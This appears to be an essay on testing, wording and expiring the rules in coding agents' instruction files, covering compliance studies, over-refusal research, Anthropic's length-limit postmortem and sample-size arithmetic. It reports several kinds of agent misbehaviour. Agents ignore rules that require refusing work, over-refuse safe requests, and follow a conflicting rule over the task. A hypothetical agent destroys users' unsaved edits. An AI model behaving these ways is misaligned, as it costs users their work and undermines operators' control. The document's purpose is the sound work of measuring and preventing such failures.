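Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whole instruction files on four coding agents. They collected 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. Each agent attempted each task without a file, with the developers' file, and with a model-generated file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and the generated files lowered it by 2%, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The increase in running costs was clearer, at 23% on these tasks with the generated files and up to 19% with the developers' files.

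The files changed how the agents worked. Agents used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, which took time and money but didn't clearly help them finish more tasks.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found much the same in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without the project's file and 55.6% with it, while Codex succeeded in 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents had usually chosen a poor design or introduced a small bug, which no fact in the file would have prevented. But one project's file included a warning that did seem useful, that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. An agent can't easily guess that. With the warning, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per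 task instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner, though this result comes from only five tasks.

These averages can hide a serious loss for one agent. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the agent whose pass rate fell by a third had followed a rule that conflicted with another line in the same file, an instruction to do exactly what the task asked. The other three agents followed the task. The affected agent passed every test when given a neutral file of the same length, so the rules, not the extra text, caused the drop.

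### Whether agents follow the rules

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 instructions in public projects with the changes that agents later made to those projects. Average compliance was 59.8%, and most instructions were either always or never followed. That figure may overstate the instructions' effect, because an agent can comply with an instruction by doing what it would have done anyway.

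A rule's wording also affects how often agents follow it. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four wordings of an instruction to put a marker comment in every Python function the agent wrote or changed. The table gives the share of sessions in which the agent marked every function.

| Wording | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the comment | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
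| Add the comment, because our audit system uses it | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| If you change a function, add the comment | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| Never change a function without the comment | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, almost never complied with any version. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence per style and a rule with no safety purpose, so the table doesn't prove that prohibitions are always weaker. It suggests that the invented team should start with "save a copy before you restore a file" rather than "never restore a file without saving a copy". It also shows that wording that works on one model can fail on another, even one from the same company.

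Rules that require an agent to hold back seem especially weak. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects' rules for AI-written code. The agents sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing that an AI had written the code. They never followed rules that required them to refuse the work or hand it to a person. One reason is that they opened the relevant file in only 12 of 347 runs. But when the researchers quoted the prohibition in the prompt, three of the four agents still never refused, and the other refused 10% of the time. To follow such a rule, an agent has to give up the task it was just given, so a check outside the model is a better choice.

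*TellOnce* (2026) supports this preference for checks. Giving agents only the rules relevant to the task, instead of the whole list, reduced violations by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points. Adding software that checked the agents' work and stepped in reduced violations by another 15 or 16 points on one benchmark.

### What happens as rules accumulate

In 2025, a test called IFScale asked 20 models to include up to 500 given words in a business report. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that the best model included only 68% of the 500, and that the errors were mostly omissions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) gave newer models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of its replies with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40, and none with 80. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) used harder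 rules, such as an exact number of paragraphs. With seven rules, GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, followed all of them less than half the time.

Much of this decline is simple multiplication. Vasileva found that a model's failures on different rules are nearly independent. If it follows each rule with probability q, it follows all k of them with probability

qᵏ

If a model follows each rule 96.5% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all 40 rules 24% of the time, which matches Sonnet 5's score. With 80 rules, that would fall to 6%. Sonnet 5 scored zero with 80 rules, so its compliance with individual rules must have fallen as well.

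In these tests every rule applies to every reply, whereas most lines in an instruction file are irrelevant to any given session. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested one simple rule in files of 25 to 500 lines, across 1,650 Claude Code sessions. File length had no detectable effect on whether Claude followed the rule. So a team should worry less about the length of its file than about how many of its rules apply at once.

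McMillan also noticed that compliance fell during a session. With each additional function Claude wrote, the odds that it followed the rule fell by about 5.6% on average, though the decline was uneven and varied by task. If this holds for other rules, an instruction to save a copy would be least reliable late in a long session, when a user may have the most unsaved work. A restore command that saves the copy automatically doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction.

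### Prohibitions that are too broad

Over-refusal means declining a safe request, such as how to kill a computer process, because it resembles a dangerous one. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes two tests of it. XSTest traced the problem to models reacting to particular words instead of the request's meaning, and OR-Bench found that safer models also tend to over-refuse more. Both tests used single chat questions, so they don't show how often a prohibition in an agent's prompt stops useful work.

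The evidence about prompts comes mostly from people who write them. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said that "do not" instructions affect Claude strongly and confuse it when they conflict with what the user wants. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that when the team read records of its own sessions, it found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude usually worked out what the user wanted but had to think harder to do so.

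A ban can also fail to prevent what it forbids. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used 2,500 prompts to study instructions not to use a particular word. When a model used the word anyway, the instruction had made the word only slightly less likely or no less likely. But Kutomanov cites an experiment by Mittal in which a model followed prohibitions almost as well when it had to do a second task at the same time, while it followed other requirements less well. The same rule can therefore be too weak in one situation and too strong in another. To test "never delete files without asking", the invented team needs cases in which deletion would destroy work and ordinary cases in which the agent should clear away temporary files without asking.

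### Anthropic's length limit

In early March 2026, Anthropic began looking into complaints that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the postmortem it published in April, explains that these complaints were at first hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback. Neither the staff's own use nor the company's tests reproduced the problem. Anthropic eventually found three separate causes:

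| Date | Change | What users noticed | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium, to reduce long delays | Claude seemed less intelligent | April 7 |
| March 26 | Claude Code was meant to clear old reasoning once after an hour's break, but a bug made it do so on every later turn | Claude was forgetful and repetitive | April 10 |
| April 16 | A new line in the system prompt limited the length of Claude's messages | Coding quality fell | April 20 |

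The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments, one running only on Anthropic's internal systems, also made the bug hard to reproduce.

The third change was a standing rule that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released the same day, was wordier than its predecessor. Anthropic had tested the rule for several weeks and found no loss of quality.

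While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran more ablations, removing lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect, with a broader set of tests than before. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line in its April 20 release. It thinks the line did harm in combination with other prompt changes.

The complaints that started the investigation began six weeks before the line was added, so they can't have been evidence against it. If Anthropic hadn't been looking for something else, the line might have stayed much longer. The 3% is hard to assess because Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks it ran or whether it means percentage points. When a company runs many tests, one will often show a drop by chance, but a similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. Since users lose little from removing a length limit, this was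 enough evidence to remove it.

Removal may need checking too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites a Reddit user's report that the length instructions were still in the prompt after their announced removal.

Anthropic promised several new controls:

- It will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.
- It will continue the ablations.
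- It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- It will limit lines written for one model to that model.
- Any change that could make Claude less capable will go through a waiting period, wider tests and a gradual release.
- More of its staff will use exactly the version that the public uses.
- It will improve its internal tool for reviewing code and release the improved version to customers.

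### Testing a proposed rule

A team can test a new rule in five steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Replay the original failures with and without the draft line. If the invented agent destroys the edits in 30 of 100 replays without the line and five of 100 with it, the line works in that situation.
2. Try variants that the person who wrote the rule hasn't seen, such as other projects and other commands that can overwrite work. A line that stops only the restore command will fail here.
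3. Run ordinary tasks in which nothing should go wrong. Record the success rate, the time taken, the questions the agent asks and the tasks it declines.
4. Put the line into the full prompt, then take it out again. This ablation can reveal clashes that don't appear when the team tests the line alone.
5. Release the rule to a small, randomly chosen share of sessions and compare them with the rest before extending it.

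The fourth step can mislead the team when two lines contain the same warning. Removing either one changes nothing, so the team may conclude that both are useless. It should also remove them together. Lines that do harm only in combination, as Anthropic suspects of its length limit, can lead to the opposite mistake, where each line looks harmful by itself.

In the third step, a neutral line of the same length as the rule makes a good comparison, as in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*. If both lines slow the agent down, the cause is the extra text.

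### How many runs it takes to see a 3% drop

Suppose the agent now succeeds on 80% of ordinary tasks, and the team wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 77%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it runs separate sets of tasks with and without the line, the number of tasks in each set is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and d is the difference between them. The answer is about 2,940.

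It is more efficient to run the same tasks both ways, since hard tasks then count equally against both versions. Only tasks that change between pass and fail matter in this comparison. If a share s of them changes, the formula becomes

n = 7.85 × s ÷ d²

In IBM's experiments, about 19% of tasks changed when the researchers simply repeated an identical run. With that value for s, the team needs:

| Drop in success rate | Separate tasks, per version | Same tasks for both versions |
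|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 290 | 150 |
| 5 points | 1,090 | 600 |
| 3 points | 2,940 | 1,660 |
| 1 point | 25,600 | 14,900 |

Detecting a ten-point drop takes 150 tasks if both versions run the same tasks, which is consistent with Khatri's simulation-based estimate of 120 to 200. If the 3% drop is relative to an 80% success rate, it is only 2.4 points, and the team needs about 2,600 tasks to detect it.

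With 150 tasks, a team would miss a real 3-point drop 87% of the time. A finding of "no regression" is therefore weak reassurance unless the team also reports how many tasks it ran. Khatri's own study could exclude only effects larger than about 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, so it could not rule out a 3-point drop.

Few teams have 1,660 good test tasks. They can repeat the ones they have, but a repeat adds less information than a new task. Suppose the line makes 3% of tasks fail every time and has no effect on the others. To detect that, the team could run about 1,900 tasks once with each version, or 800 tasks three times each, which takes 2,400 runs per version. Repeats also can't reveal harm to kinds of tasks that aren't in the set. That was probably part of Anthropic's problem, since a broader set of tests revealed harm that several weeks of testing had missed.

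Live traffic provides larger samples. If the invented company compares two random groups of 2,000 sessions a day each, it can detect a 3-point drop in the success rate in a day and a half, provided it can tell which sessions succeeded. Confirming the benefit takes longer. To show that losses have fallen from one in 1,000 sessions to one in 5,000, the company needs about 15,000 sessions in each group, or just over a week.

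Testing a rule with thousands of runs makes most sense when its benefit is modest and it will apply to every session, as Anthropic's length limit did. A rule that prevents a severe loss may not need that many, because a possible 3-point drop on other tasks may not change the decision.

### Rules that expire

*I cut my agent’s instruction file by 62% and kept every rule* describes how one programmer's file grew from 136 lines in March to 465 in August. Every incident had added a rule, with its story, an example and a justification. The programmer sorted the contents into 62 entries and found that the agent needed to see only 25 of them all the time. Most of the others moved to files that the agent opens for particular tasks. Some rules that the programmer remembered as being recorded elsewhere existed only in private notes, so a quick clean-up would have lost them. The programmer didn't test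 whether the agent behaved differently afterwards.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring such files and maintaining them like any other configuration. One way to do that is to make new rules provisional, so that each one lapses unless somebody renews it. The invented team could store a short record with each rule, outside the text that the agent reads:

| Item | Example |
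|---|---|
| Rule | Save a copy before any command that can overwrite uncommitted work |
| Reason | 110 losses in one week, with links to the logs |
| Evidence | Edits lost in 30 of 100 replays without the rule and five of 100 with it |
| Tested on | The model's exact name and version |
| Owner | One named engineer |
| Expiry | In 90 days, or when the model changes |

A later reader can use the reason to see which failures to replay. The owner has to approve changes and answer for the result. Shihipar told Willison that Claude Code's system prompt already has such an owner. The expiry date creates pressure to remove old rules, which is missing for drug labels and safety paperwork. It works particularly well for stopgaps such as OpenAI's line about goblins.

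The harm a rule prevents should determine what happens to it on that date. A rule about style can lapse if nobody defends it, but a rule that protects users' work should stay until someone has replayed the failures without it. Otherwise, users could face the old risk again just because the rule's owner was too busy to review it.

The team can also permanently leave the rule out of a small random share of sessions. Failures in those sessions help show what the rule prevents in the others, which would otherwise go unrecorded. In the invented case, if the team withheld the rule from 5% of sessions, about one user a day would lose two hours' work. That is hard to justify when the team can learn the same thing from replays, but it would be reasonable for a rule about tone or format.

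### Retesting with each new model

Failure rates can change a lot from one model to the next, as they did between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule's wording that worked on the old model may also fail on the new one.

Suppose the old model fails in 60% of runs and the new one in 1%, and a rule halves both rates. In 1,000 runs, the rule would prevent 300 failures by the old model but only five by the new one, so it could easily be worth its drawbacks for the old model but not for the new one. The team would also need about 300 runs of the new model, compared with four of the old one, to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure without the rule. A team that switches models should therefore measure the failure rate again before it copies its old rules across.

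Anthropic has gone furthest in removing old rules. In July 2026 it reported cutting more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Cat Wu, who also works on Claude Code, told Willison that only the most advanced models have the short version, while older ones keep the full prompt.

Wu said some of the deleted instructions were right in 90% of cases and wrong in the other 10%. One was to always verify changes to a website's appearance, which applied even when the user had asked for a quick correction to the wording. Anthropic also replaced a rule that Claude write no code comments by default, and never more than one short line, with a more general rule to match the surrounding code. Anthropic says older models often wrote incorrect comments without the strict rule, so it was probably right when the company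 added it.

OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.6. In a passage Willison quotes, it reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding tests and cut costs by 33–67%. Those prompts had simpler tool descriptions and fewer repeated instructions and examples, so the result doesn't show that removing safety rules improves an agent.

"No measurable loss" also depends on what the tests measure. Anthropic writes that it originally gave Claude strong guidance to prevent disasters such as deleted files, and has since found it can remove many such constraints. A coding test that checks only whether the program works would not detect that the agent had erased someone's unfinished edits. Even a test that checked for this would need thousands of tasks to reveal a loss that happens once in 1,000 sessions. Before removing a rule of this kind, a team should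 replay the failures that led to it.

Suppose the invented company adopts a new model, and 100 replays without the rule about saving a copy produce no losses. The failure rate in that situation could still be as high as 3%, a tenth of the old rate, which would mean about two losses a day. At the old rate of 30%, the rule could save users almost 80 times as much time as it takes, so it remains worthwhile until the failure rate falls below about 0.4%. The team would need about 800 replays without a loss to be confident that the rate is that low.
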